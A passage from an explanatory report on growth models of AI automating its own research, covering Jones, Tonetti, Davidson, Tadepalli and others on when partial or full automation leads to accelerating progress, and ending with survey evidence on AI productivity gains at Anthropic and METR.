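At σ = 0, the ceiling doubles every year, as it would if the laboratory doubled its staff. At σ = 0.5, it quadruples every year. In Jones's model, steady growth requires rising effort, which steady automation provides.

The general result follows from the formula for the ceiling, L(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)). Suppose the number of people, L, grows at a rate n and the human-only share, 1 − α, shrinks at a rate x. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its parts, and raising something to a power multiplies its growth rate by that power. The ceiling therefore grows at the rate n + x/(1 − σ). In the long run, technology grows r times as fast as effort, so its growth rate is

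r(n + x/(1 − σ))

If the automated share is fixed, x is zero and the growth rate is rn. If x is constant and positive, growth stays higher as long as automation continues at that rate, even though α never reaches 1. For the laboratory that doubles its staff every year, with r = 1 and σ = 0.5, halving the human-only share every year would make A grow eightfold a year instead of twofold. If automation then stopped, A would eventually go back to doubling every year.

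Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones derived the same result for the production of goods in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, which first appeared in 2017. In the version Trammell and Korinek present, workers concentrate on fewer tasks as automation spreads, so if machines are plentiful, automation has the same effect on output as making workers more productive. Output grows exponentially if a constant fraction of the remaining tasks is automated every year.

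The result applies to AI research only if there is enough AI labour, because effort can't exceed the total labour of people and AI. With a constant staff and σ = 0.5, AI labour would also have to quadruple every year. The leading companies' stock of chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If they used a constant share of those chips to run agents, the growth in chips would supply most of the required increase, and agents that needed less computing power could supply the rest.

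The number of research tasks is a more serious limit. If Epoch AI's list of just over sixty tasks were complete and its tasks had equal weight, halving the number not yet automated six times would leave about one. The tasks could be divided further, but the last pieces are probably the hardest to automate. Constant fractional automation is therefore plausible for some years, but not indefinitely.

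During those years, the current value of α is a poor guide to growth. If neither of two laboratories hires and σ is 0, one that has automated 90% of its research and can go no further has a ceiling of 10. If the other has automated 50% and halves its human-only share every year, its ceiling starts at 2 but passes 10 by the third year and keeps rising, so its effort can keep growing after the first laboratory's has stopped.

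In the second laboratory, each year's automation multiplies the ceiling by the same factor, even though α rises by 25 percentage points in the first year and by only about 3 in the fourth. Someone looking at a chart of α could easily conclude that automation was running out. If α instead rose from 0.5 by a steady 10 points a year, the chart would show a straight line, but the human-only share would shrink by 20% in the first year, 25% in the second and 50% in the fourth, and disappear in the fifth.

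### Full automation

At α = 1, the number of human researchers no longer affects progress. Research effort depends on how many chips a company uses to run AI researchers and how much research each chip can do. Suppose the number of chips is fixed and doubling A allows the company to run twice as many AI researchers. R is then proportional to A, so Jones's equation gives a growth rate proportional to

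A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also shows that growth speeds up as A rises only if λ > β, which is equivalent to r > 1. If r < 1, each doubling of A doubles the company's researchers, but the next doubling takes more than twice as much work. Full automation is therefore not enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with one AI researcher that writes a paper a month. After two papers, its efficiency has doubled, so the same chips can run two such researchers. If the next two doublings require 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the later two require only 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress accelerates. Ideas get harder to find in both examples, but the difficulty grows faster than the workforce only in the first.

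How much the pace changes depends on λ as well as r. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

| Returns to research r | Change in doubling time at λ = 1 | At λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 16% longer |
| 1 | None | None |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter | 9% shorter |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 21% shorter |

Eth and Davidson use λ = 1, which ignores duplicated effort. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic and that correcting it would make both acceleration and slowdown milder. The difference can be large when r is close to 1. *GATE* uses λ = 0.4 and β = 0.32, though β is uncertain by roughly a factor of ten. With those values r is 1.25, so progress would accelerate, but its pace would double only after A had grown nearly 6,000-fold (12.5 doublings).

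Progress can be fast even when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson give an example in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so AI software would improve about thirtyfold in just under a year. They consider this roughly similar to the current yearly improvement from better software and more hardware together.

Fully automated research can also settle at a high, steady rate of progress if the number of chips keeps growing. The growth rate of research effort is then the sum of the growth rates of A and the number of chips. With r below 1, A grows r/(1 − r) times as fast as the number of chips, so at r = 0.8 each doubling of the chips brings four doublings of A. Progress would be very rapid but would slow down if the number of chips stopped growing. Trammell and Korinek make a similar calculation for the whole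 economy, in which machines accumulate as output grows. At r = 1/3, automating all research would raise the long-run growth rate of technology from a third of the population growth rate to half of it.

The calculation for fixed chips assumes that doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers. But A measures savings in the computing power needed to train a model, while the number of researchers depends on the computing power needed to run one. Training and running efficiency have sometimes improved together. Eth and Davidson cite an OpenAI finding that in image recognition, training efficiency doubled every 16 months and running efficiency every 15. Tadepalli warns that a better model adds no researchers if it needs no less computing power to run. In his model, a fixed number of researchers, whether AI or human, can't sustain exponential growth.

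The returns to research may also change when AI takes over. Trammell and Korinek suggest that one large AI system might duplicate less work than many separate people, which would raise λ. A company could also run many copies of its best AI researcher, whereas the average ability of human researchers may have fallen as more people went into research. One estimate that allows for such a decline puts r for the economy at 3/5 instead of 1/3. But AI researchers might run short of experiments, or of information that only comes from using AI in the real world. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall eventually in any case, because there must be a limit to what a fixed number of chips can do, though they see no reason to think the first fully automated systems will be close to it.

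Some economists don't accept that growth depends on r in this way. In one group of models that Trammell and Korinek describe, adding researchers can raise the growth rate only up to a maximum, perhaps because many experiments have to follow one another. Full automation would then take a company to that maximum but might not speed up progress any further. The usual data can't rule this out because they show only the ratio of λ to β, not whether both are high or both are close to zero.

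### Seventy years of automation in the American economy

To measure how machines have gradually taken over human tasks in the American economy, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in several industries and estimate what share machines did in each decade. They call this a "heroic measurement". By this measure, machines did about 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. The share done only by humans therefore shrank by about 1.7% a year.

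The economy grew no faster when the automated share was 81% than when it was 33%, as the formula for a steadily shrinking human-only share predicts. With Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3 for σ, a 1.7% annual decline in the human-only share should raise labour productivity by 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4% a year. They measured 2.3%, so automation accounts for nearly all labour productivity growth.

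They also estimated what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no more tasks. At least 87% of the growth in productivity (output beyond what extra workers and capital explain) would have disappeared. The remaining human tasks would have increasingly held back the rest of the economy, as they would in a laboratory that stops automating more of its work.

These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If machines had taken over tasks only half as fast, automation would account for about half of the growth in labour productivity instead of all of it. The results also depend on σ. The lost growth would be 57% at σ = 0.1 and 134% at σ = 0.5, where a loss above 100% means that productivity would have fallen.

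### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti extend their model to research. New ideas make machines much better at their tasks and people slightly better at theirs. Firms switch a task to machines once machines become cheaper. Research in the model uses the economy's output as its input, so automating production also automates research. More automation leads to more output, more research and more ideas, which lead to more automation. They take λ = 1 and the equivalent of β = 3 from Bloom and colleagues, so r is 1/3.

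In one simulated future, AI continues the past pattern of automation, and in the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | AI continues the past | The whole economy becomes like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people at a given task | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year, at first | 1.7% | 4% |
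| Economic growth | 2.5% in 2075 | 9.6% in 2040 |
| Income compared with steady growth | 13% higher in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

When the model produces infinite income, it has broken down mathematically, so the result is not a forecast. It still shows how strong the feedback is once few human tasks remain.

For each future, Jones and Tonetti try three assumptions about the last tasks: people always do 3% of them, people's share approaches zero without ever reaching it, or machines eventually take over everything. If AI continues past trends, the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. Balsinde (2026) reports in *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of Jones and Tonetti's February talk, that income would take about two centuries to become infinite under full automation. So if automation is slow, whether the last few tasks can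 be automated hardly affects growth this century, but how fast machines improve makes a visible difference within a few years.

The strength of the feedback in their model depends on a number, Φ, which combines the returns to research, how much new ideas improve machines, and the share of the economy's income that goes to machines. Φ plays the same role as r does under full automation. Growth settles at a steady rate if Φ is below 1 and explodes if it is above 1. When AI continues past trends, Φ is 0.95, which would eventually bring growth of 19% a year, but only after a very long transition. In the other future, Φ is 2.06, but the explosion still takes about 40 years because human tasks limit output until machines have taken over nearly all of them.

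The numbers are provisional. In January 2026 Jones and Tonetti estimated that machines had improved at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people and other sources of productivity combined, and in March they lowered this to at least 3 points. By May, the fast scenario in Charles Jones's slides had growth of 13.0% in 2040, up from 9.6%. The general pattern did not change, and growth still accelerates, but over decades.

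### Is the past a good guide?

Critics object that Jones and Tonetti's slow acceleration follows from the historical data they use. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, praises their account of past growth but thinks the last three to five years should change our views more than a model fitted to several decades of data allows. For example, AI might slow the rate at which ideas get harder to find by helping scientists combine earlier discoveries, and it might reduce duplicated work by helping them direct their research better. The first effect would lower β in Jones's equation and the second would raise λ, but Jones and Tonetti keep both constant.

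Coey also points out that the model has a single stock of ideas, which improves machines at every task in the same proportion. In reality, companies have a strong incentive to direct research at whatever task is holding them back. The model therefore can't represent AI that improves AI more quickly than it improves everything else. It also leaves out digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human workforce. Coey was discussing an earlier version, but the future based on the computer industry addresses only part of this criticism, because it makes machines improve faster without giving AI research a feedback loop of its own.

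Jones and Tonetti assume that either a machine or a person does each task. Coey suggests also letting people use AI to do a task better, which could make the model more realistic without speeding up automation. If AI helps people with the hardest tasks, those tasks may hold back growth less even while people still do them.

Charles Jones observes that electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet automated much work over 150 years, yet American income per person kept growing by about 2% a year. Perhaps growth would have slowed without them, and perhaps AI is the latest invention to keep it going. Electricity and computers took about 50 years to change the economy. Driverless cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a well-known 2005 race for them. Because reading scans is only part of their job, radiologists are more numerous and better paid than in 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton,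 a pioneer of deep learning, argued that hospitals should stop training them.

Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He thinks growth could explode, but slowly, because a large acceleration requires machines to take over the vast majority of the tasks that hold back the economy.

His examples are stronger evidence about the economy than about AI research. Driverless cars need roads, regulators and customers, while an AI company can give its researchers a new agent on the day it is ready. Automation may already be moving faster in AI research than elsewhere. In the computer industry, the fastest case that Jones and Tonetti simulate, machines take over about 4% of the remaining human tasks each year. At Anthropic, the human-only share would have shrunk by about a quarter in the six months to August 2026 if tasks led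 by Claude counted as automated, but by the strictest count it did not shrink at all.

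## When better AI automates more of its own research

The laboratory that halved its human-only share every year did so regardless of whether its AI improved. A real company can automate more of its research only as its AI improves, and the AI improves partly through research that earlier AI did. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points out that as the automated share rises, each improvement speeds up a larger part of the work.

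### From a fifth of the tasks to all of them

Davidson (2023) wrote *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* for the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. It models how long AI would take to go from automating 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to automating all of them.

Davidson's model measures AI by its effective compute, the computing power used in the largest training run multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. His best guess was that AI able to do every cognitive task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, though he considered anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. If the automated share of tasks rose evenly between these two points, each tenfold increase in effective compute would add 20 percentage points.

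Effective compute grows because companies spend more on training, chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. As it grows, AI takes over more of the research on chips and algorithms, which then improve faster.

| What the calculation includes | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| A rough average for growth in human investment | 8 |
| A fuller model of investment and its bottlenecks, with no help from AI | 12 |
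| The same model, with AI taking over a growing share of the work | 5 |
| Median of many simulations with varied inputs | 3 |

The feedback from partial automation therefore cuts the time from 12 years to 5. If the count covers only tasks in software and hardware research, the median rises from about 3 years to 4.3. AI research is probably easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so AI reaches 20% of it earlier, when progress is still slower. The middle 80% of simulations for research tasks range from 1.6 to 14.6 years.

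In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a post about a draft of the report, Davidson writes that he used to worry that if AI could do only 90% of tasks, the other 10% would limit its impact. Through this work, he came to think that such AI would speed up AI research and attract so much investment that it would soon be able to do the rest. The human ceiling at α = 0.9 would then matter only briefly.

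This is a good reply to anyone who treats the automated share as fixed, but it assumes that more of the same kind of progress can automate the last tasks. The post also questions this assumption. Its model places all tasks on a single scale of difficulty, while AI is much better than people at some tasks and much worse at others. AI does well where training data is plentiful and answers are easy to check, so it might automate 20% of tasks long before it can do the others. Partly for this reason, Davidson gave about a 40% chance that the transition would take more than five years.

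Davidson's numbers are now mainly of historical interest. When he wrote, he thought that AI could not readily automate even 1% of cognitive tasks, and his model's median date for AI that could do all of them was 2043.

Davidson's calculation assumes that budgets grow and chips improve over the five years, so it doesn't show whether software could accelerate by itself. Eth and Davidson's later report for Forethought holds computing power fixed, but it covers only the period after AI can do all of the research. Tadepalli's later model also holds chips and staff fixed but, like Davidson's calculation, includes the gradual rise in the share of research that is automated.

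### Two conditions for acceleration

In Tadepalli's model, AI can improve in two ways. Its capability is the share of research tasks that it can do, and its efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of inference compute. Both depend on A, which here stands for the general level of AI technology. The human-only share is

1 − α = A^(−μ)

If μ is 1, each doubling of A halves the human-only share. Ten doublings cut it to about a thousandth of its starting value, but it never reaches zero. With a fixed stock of chips, the supply of AI labour is proportional to A^η, so if η is 1, it doubles each time A doubles.

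As in Jones's model, technology grows at a rate proportional to R^λ A^(−β). If effort R is proportional to A^m, this rate is proportional to A^(λm − β), so progress speeds up only if λm is greater than β.

Two limits determine m. Research effort can't exceed the total labour of people and AI. Since the number of people is fixed, AI labour eventually makes up nearly all of that total, which then grows as A^η. Effort also can't exceed the human ceiling, L(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)). Replacing 1 − α with A^(−μ) turns this into

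L × A^(μ/(1−σ))

In the long run, effort grows as fast as the slower of these two limits, so m is the smaller of η and μ/(1 − σ). Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires both

λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

AI labour has to grow fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find, and the human steps have to disappear fast enough for that labour to be useful. The human steps can disappear more slowly when tasks can partly replace each other. At σ = 0.5, the human-only share needs to shrink only half as fast as at σ = 0.

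Three hypothetical laboratories start at α = 0.5 with equal amounts of AI and human labour. If σ, λ and β are all 0.5, the conditions become η > 1 and μ > 0.5, and research effort must rise in proportion to A to keep the pace steady.

| What holds | Effect of each doubling of A | Human-only share after 10 doublings | Pace after 2 doublings | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both conditions | AI labour triples, human-only share halves | 0.05% | 1.1 times | 1.9 times | 5.3 times |
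| Only the efficiency condition | AI labour triples, human-only share falls by a fifth | 5% | 0.9 times | 0.7 times | 0.4 times |
| Only the capability condition | AI labour rises by half, human-only share halves | 0.05% | 0.6 times | 0.4 times | 0.2 times |

Pace means A's growth rate relative to its starting growth rate. After ten doublings, A is 1,024 times its starting level, so research effort must also be 1,024 times its starting level to keep the starting pace. If efficiency alone improves fast enough, the laboratory has 59,000 times as much AI labour as it started with, but, as in Baumol's argument, the 5% of tasks that people still do limit research effort to about 170 times its starting level.

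The laboratory where only capability improves fast enough has automated 99.95% of its research, yet it progresses at a fifth of its original pace. This is because its chips supply only 58 times as much AI labour as before, and the laboratory has to spread that labour over more tasks. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because both add researchers.

When both conditions hold, progress keeps speeding up even though α never reaches 1, so self-sustaining acceleration doesn't require full automation in this model. It depends on how fast the human-only share shrinks as AI improves.

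### Turning task lengths into an automated share

Nobody has a complete list of research tasks with a record of which ones AI can do. Anthropic's index comes close, but the company publishes only totals. Tadepalli therefore uses METR's time horizon to estimate how fast the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. By the METR figures he uses, the horizon of the leading models has doubled every 131 days since 2023.

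To convert the horizon into a share of research, he assumes that a task's difficulty depends only on how long it takes a person, so a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. The automated share is then the fraction of research hours spent on tasks within the horizon.

The human-only share of the work is the share of hours in tasks longer than AI's time horizon. Tadepalli assumes that long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of hours in tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k). Fitting this to the METR tasks that took people more than four hours gives k = 1.31. Each doubling of the horizon then cuts the human-only share to 2^(−1.31), or about 40%, of its previous value, so AI takes over about 60% of the remaining work. Under the Pareto assumption, this fraction doesn't depend on the current horizon.

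For example, suppose half of a laboratory's research hours go to tasks beyond the current horizon.

| Doublings of the horizon | Time at 131 days per doubling | Human-only share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 50% |
| 1 | 4 months | 20% |
| 2 | 9 months | 8% |
| 3 | 13 months | 3% |
| 4 | 17 months | 1% |

Some of the growth in the horizon came from larger training runs. A company with a fixed stock of chips couldn't keep enlarging them. Tadepalli uses an estimate that better software accounts for 46% of the growth. With software improvements alone, the horizon would double about every nine months instead of every four, and the four doublings in the table would take about three years.

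### The two returns

A has no natural unit, so nobody can measure μ and η directly. But if technology and research effort both grew at steady rates in the past, effort must have grown just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Tadepalli therefore rewrites each condition as a requirement that a ratio of growth rates exceed 1.

The efficiency return is the growth rate of AI efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labour. The amount of work AI can do with the same inference compute is now growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the number of staff at the leading laboratories has been growing about 2.4-fold a year. As continuous growth rates these are 0.92 and 0.86, so the efficiency return is 1.07.

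The capability return is the rate at which better software shrinks the human-only share, divided by (1 − σ) times the growth rate of research labour. The horizon's continuous growth rate is 1.93 a year, so with σ = 0.61 the return is

(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93)/(0.39 × 0.86)

or about 3.45 before rounding. Both returns are above 1, so these central estimates imply self-sustaining acceleration. When cumulative research doubles, AI becomes about 2.1 times as efficient and the human-only share shrinks by a factor of about 2.5, which raises the human ceiling 11-fold. Actual research effort rises much less than that, because AI labour becomes the limit.

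The efficiency return is so close to 1 that small choices in how it is estimated can put it above or below 1. Tadepalli averages four estimates of efficiency growth. He gives half the weight to one based on the prices of open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). By that estimate, the compute needed for a fixed score on graduate-level science questions fell 3.2-fold a year. The other three concern the efficiency of training and range from about 1.1-fold to 2.7-fold a year. Using the price-based estimate alone would raise the efficiency return to 1.36. Counting experimental compute as a research input would lower it to 0.8, because inputs would have grown faster. In his model, lowering the central estimate by about 6% is enough to prevent acceleration.

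To see how far such uncertainties matter, Tadepalli drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on published evidence.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns are above 1, so progress accelerates | 49% |
| Only the capability return is above 1 | 37% |
| Only the efficiency return is above 1 | 7% |
| Neither is above 1 | 7% |

The efficiency return was the lower of the two, and therefore the tighter limit, in 80% of draws. It is also the main source of uncertainty. Progress accelerated in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%.

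The 49% depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose for his inputs, and he warns against reading it as the probability that AI research will accelerate by itself. He treated every value of σ from 0 to 0.83 as equally likely because the published estimates are spread over that range, not because there is reason to think the values are equally plausible. He also drew each input independently of the others.

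Taking more draws would not correct the faults in the data. For instance, the data on staff growth mostly cover late 2022 onwards, while the price-based estimate of efficiency covers April 2024 to November 2025. All of the data also come from a period when computing power grew quickly, whereas self-sustaining acceleration concerns a company whose computing power has stopped growing. Because the efficiency return is so close to 1, correcting any of these problems could move a large share of the draws across the threshold.

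### Do long tasks differ only in length?

The capability return looks safer than the efficiency return because it is so far above 1. With the other parameters at their central values, it would still be about 1.35 under Amdahl's assumption of σ = 0, and about 1.9 with σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. But the estimate assumes that a long task is difficult only because it is long, and there is little evidence for this.

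Tadepalli estimates k from 96 tasks that METR timed people doing. Only 15 of them took more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. METR estimates that 31 tasks in its suite take eight hours or more, but it has measured times for only five of those. The research projects that people still do themselves can take weeks, so applying the curve to them means extrapolating well beyond the data.

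The fit also depends on the cutoff for long tasks. If the curve starts at one hour instead of four, k falls from 1.31 to 0.52, and each doubling of the horizon automates 30% of the remaining work instead of 60%. With σ = 0.3, the lower k would reduce the capability return to about 0.8. A study of programmers working on their own open-source projects gives a higher k, 1.87, but its organisers had asked for tasks of no more than two hours, which makes long tasks look rarer than they are.

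Better data on length would still not show whether length is what makes tasks hard. METR scores its tasks on 16 features that make real work messy. They average 3.2, and none scores above 8. METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from real work in having automatic scoring, a clearly defined scope and little outside context. AI can more easily automate tasks whose answers are easy to check, as noted in the post on Davidson's model. So the horizon may be growing faster on METR's tasks than it would on typical research.

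Some of the hardest research tasks are short, so the time a task takes a person is not enough to predict when AI will take it over. A researcher may need a week to move a program from one kind of chip to another, but only an hour to decide which of five ideas should get the company's next large training run. AI has nevertheless taken over programming first, and now writes most of the code at AI companies while people still choose most of the research questions.

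METR's recent results also suggest that being able to finish long tasks isn't enough, since models that can complete a task that takes a working week still fall short on work that calls for judgement. If the horizon were now 40 hours, Tadepalli's curve would leave people with about 4% of the hours in METR's suite. By Anthropic's index, Claude led 26% of the company's research in August 2026. The two figures needn't match, because METR's suite isn't a sample of Anthropic's work, but the gap is very large.

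At Tadepalli's central values, and with training runs still growing, the human-only share should shrink by about 72% in six months. At Anthropic it shrank by only about a quarter, even if work led by Claude counts as automated. Replacing the rate from the time horizon with the rate from the index, and changing nothing else, lowers the capability return from 3.45 to about 0.8.

That calculation is rough, based on six months of one company's self-rated index, but it shows how much the high capability return depends on the assumption about length. If that assumption is badly wrong, capability could be the tighter limit, rather than efficiency.

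### What the model leaves out

Tadepalli leaves out experimental compute, so his two conditions are best seen as requirements for AI labour. A full account would need a third condition for experiments, because a shortage of them could stop an acceleration even if both returns were well above 1.

The model also gives little weight to superhuman judgement. It treats doing a task very well as equivalent to doing it adequately at a lower price, so an AI far better than people at choosing experiments would count only as more efficient at that task. In the *AI 2027* forecast, such an AI can greatly speed up progress by making every other step more productive. If that is right, the model underestimates the chance of acceleration.

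The model never reaches full automation, which some forecasters expect within a few years, but it gives some idea of what would change. If no task needed a person, the human ceiling and the capability condition would both disappear. The efficiency condition would remain, because the company would still need a fast-growing supply of AI labour. In the simulations, the efficiency return was above 1 in 56% of draws, so dropping the capability condition would raise the share with acceleration only from 49% to 56%. On these estimates, whether AI can do the last few research tasks matters less than how quickly AI gets cheaper to run. But that conclusion depends on the high capability return. If people's share of the work shrinks more slowly than the time horizon suggests, automating the last tasks would matter much more.

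### Feedback from the rest of the economy

A company whose AI improves can usually sell more of it and buy more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, includes this kind of feedback. In its model, research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive, as when better chips help people develop better software, and higher output pays for more research. The paper finds that growth keeps accelerating if these technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

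In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, growth becomes infinite within six years if software research is fully automated and other sectors are 5% automated. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, this takes about 40 years. Much of the difference probably comes from the starting point, since the six-year simulation assumes software research is already automated, while Jones and Tonetti's economy has to automate its remaining tasks gradually. The six-year simulation is therefore weak evidence about how soon partial automation could lead to such growth.

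Davidson and colleagues also examine bottlenecks, and find that the remaining human tasks can stop an acceleration only if AI takes them over too slowly. This agrees with Tadepalli's capability condition.

Cunningham and colleagues apply the same theory to an AI company and show how separate feedback loops add up. Suppose that improving algorithms by 10% makes AI capable enough to increase the work that improves them further by 6%, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. This loop has a strength of 0.6. Progress accelerates only if the combined strength of all loops exceeds 1, so with this loop alone it slows. If reinvested revenue adds loops with a combined strength of 0.5, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. This acceleration isn't self-sustaining in the strict sense, because the company has to keep adding chips. It would also probably be slower than acceleration through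 software alone, since chips and data centres take time to build.

### Growth spurts

Tadepalli assumes that μ and η stay the same however advanced AI becomes. Under that assumption, an acceleration never ends once it starts. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that AI will improve some parts of model training more than others, which can produce a spurt of growth that then fades.

Suppose that training a model involves two processes, both of them necessary, with efficiencies A₁ and A₂. Since efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed, and the compute needed for the two processes adds up,

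1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose also that 90 of every 100 units of compute go to the process AI can improve, and the other 10 go to the process it can't. AI doubles A₂ in the first year, and each further doubling takes 25% less time than the one before.

| Doubling of A₂ | Time it takes | Total compute needed afterwards | Overall efficiency A | Growth of A, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 55 | 1.8 | 82% |
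| 2nd | 9 months | 32.5 | 3.1 | 102% |
| 3rd | 6.8 months | 21.3 | 4.7 | 113% |
| 4th | 5.1 months | 15.6 | 6.4 | 107% |
| 5th | 3.8 months | 12.8 | 7.8 | 87% |
| 6th | 2.8 months | 11.4 | 8.8 | 63% |

Overall efficiency grows faster and faster for more than two years. Its growth then slows, even though AI is improving its own part of the process more quickly than ever. By the sixth doubling, the part that AI can't improve takes 10 of the remaining 11.4 units, and A can never rise above 10. This example assumes that A₂ keeps accelerating, which is optimistic. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, improvements in A₂ come from more capable AI, which depends on overall efficiency, so growth in A₂ would slow too.

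A spurt can also end because an algorithm approaches a natural limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's basic calculations on a chip. If kernels already use half of the chip's capacity, perfecting them could only double their efficiency. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making trained models run faster, and less with designing new architectures. Claude's success at speeding up training code fits this pattern. If AI later learned to improve architecture design too, a new spurt could begin.

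Progress in algorithms could also keep accelerating without the acceleration spreading to other abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities AI needs to improve algorithms from the broad ones that make it useful in the economy. The feedback loop requires only the narrow ones. Computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimization tasks, so AI might become very good at improving training while a lack of data holds it back in, say, medicine or management.

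Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches similar conclusions using a number like the reproduction number of an epidemic. The number is the ratio of how much a gain in AI raises later research productivity to how much harder it makes further progress. If a gain raises productivity by 3% and makes progress 2% harder, the number is 1.5, and each gain leads to larger ones. As research nears the limits of a given approach, further progress gets harder and the number falls below 1. A scientific breakthrough could raise it again.

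The model also limits how fast the loop can run, because an improvement has to go into a new AI system before it can help with research. If this step takes as long as before, extra staff or chips can't make the loop much faster. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and six months between systems, the effect of an improvement can't double faster than about every ten months. If the gap between systems falls to three months, the fastest possible doubling time is about five months.

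Burtsev also finds that an industry can be above the threshold even when no single laboratory is. Suppose an improvement at one of two similar laboratories leads to further gains worth 0.7 of the original at that laboratory and 0.4 at its competitor, which copies the idea or buys the resulting model. Neither laboratory could sustain the process alone at 0.7, but the combined gains are 1.1 times the original. Measuring one company's feedback could therefore understate the feedback in AI research as a whole.

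Rapid progress alone doesn't show that the number is above 1. When the number first rises above 1, gains build up so slowly that they can look like ordinary progress. Burtsev argues that to tell whether it is above 1, researchers need to measure, over several generations of AI, how much each improvement adds to later research and how much harder further progress becomes.

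## How much faster AI research has become

Nobody has yet made the measurements Burtsev asks for, which would span several generations of AI. Most published evidence covers things that are easier to count, such as lines of code or hours saved. Measures closer to research progress itself tend to show smaller gains.

### More code

At Anthropic, the lines of code merged per engineer per day stayed about the same from 2021 to 2024. The number began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when agents began to work alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 level. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because a count of lines doesn't measure their quality. The timing of the rise is more informative than its size, because both turning points coincide with changes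 in what Claude could do. Claude is therefore very likely the main cause.

There has been a similar surge across software in general. Anthropic notes that GitHub, where programmers build most of the world's software, received about a billion commits (saved changes to code) in all of 2025. By the middle of 2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, about 14 times the 2025 rate. The output of useful software may have grown less than that, because agents can split their work into many small changes.

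### What people say they gain

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should have kept people from counting work they did only because AI made it easy. Anthropic finds the answer plausible but expects the true gain was somewhat lower, since many people may not have thought hard about the question.

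A broader survey produced lower figures. From February to April 2026, METR (2026) questioned 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. Their median estimate was that AI made them about 3 times as fast, but they said it raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on how the question was worded.

The speedup on a researcher's tasks can differ from the increase in the value of her work. Suppose she works 40 hours in a week. With AI, she completes experiments that would have taken her 60 hours without it and builds an interactive chart of the results that would have taken another 60. Her speedup is 3, since she did 120 hours' worth of tasks in 40 hours. But she would never have spent 60 hours on the chart, which is worth only as much to her project as 10 hours of her usual work. The value of her week is therefore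 70 hours' worth, or 1.75 times what it would have been without AI. Value is the better guide to research effort, although it is harder to judge.

METR asked about value in three ways. Two of the questions were how many months people would have needed, without AI, to produce work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have to hire to replace them. The answers should have been close, but they ranged from 1.4 to 2, which suggests that people can't estimate the quantity precisely.

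There are also signs that some of the estimates are too high. Seven people gave at least two answers of 10 times or more. METR could look at the public work of two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people had overestimated how much AI helped them. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email replied, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer.

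The trend is probably more reliable than the level. Asked the same question about different dates, the median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. However, the 2025 figure relies on memory, and people who believe AI is improving quickly may remember the past as slower than it was.

### Trials with and without AI

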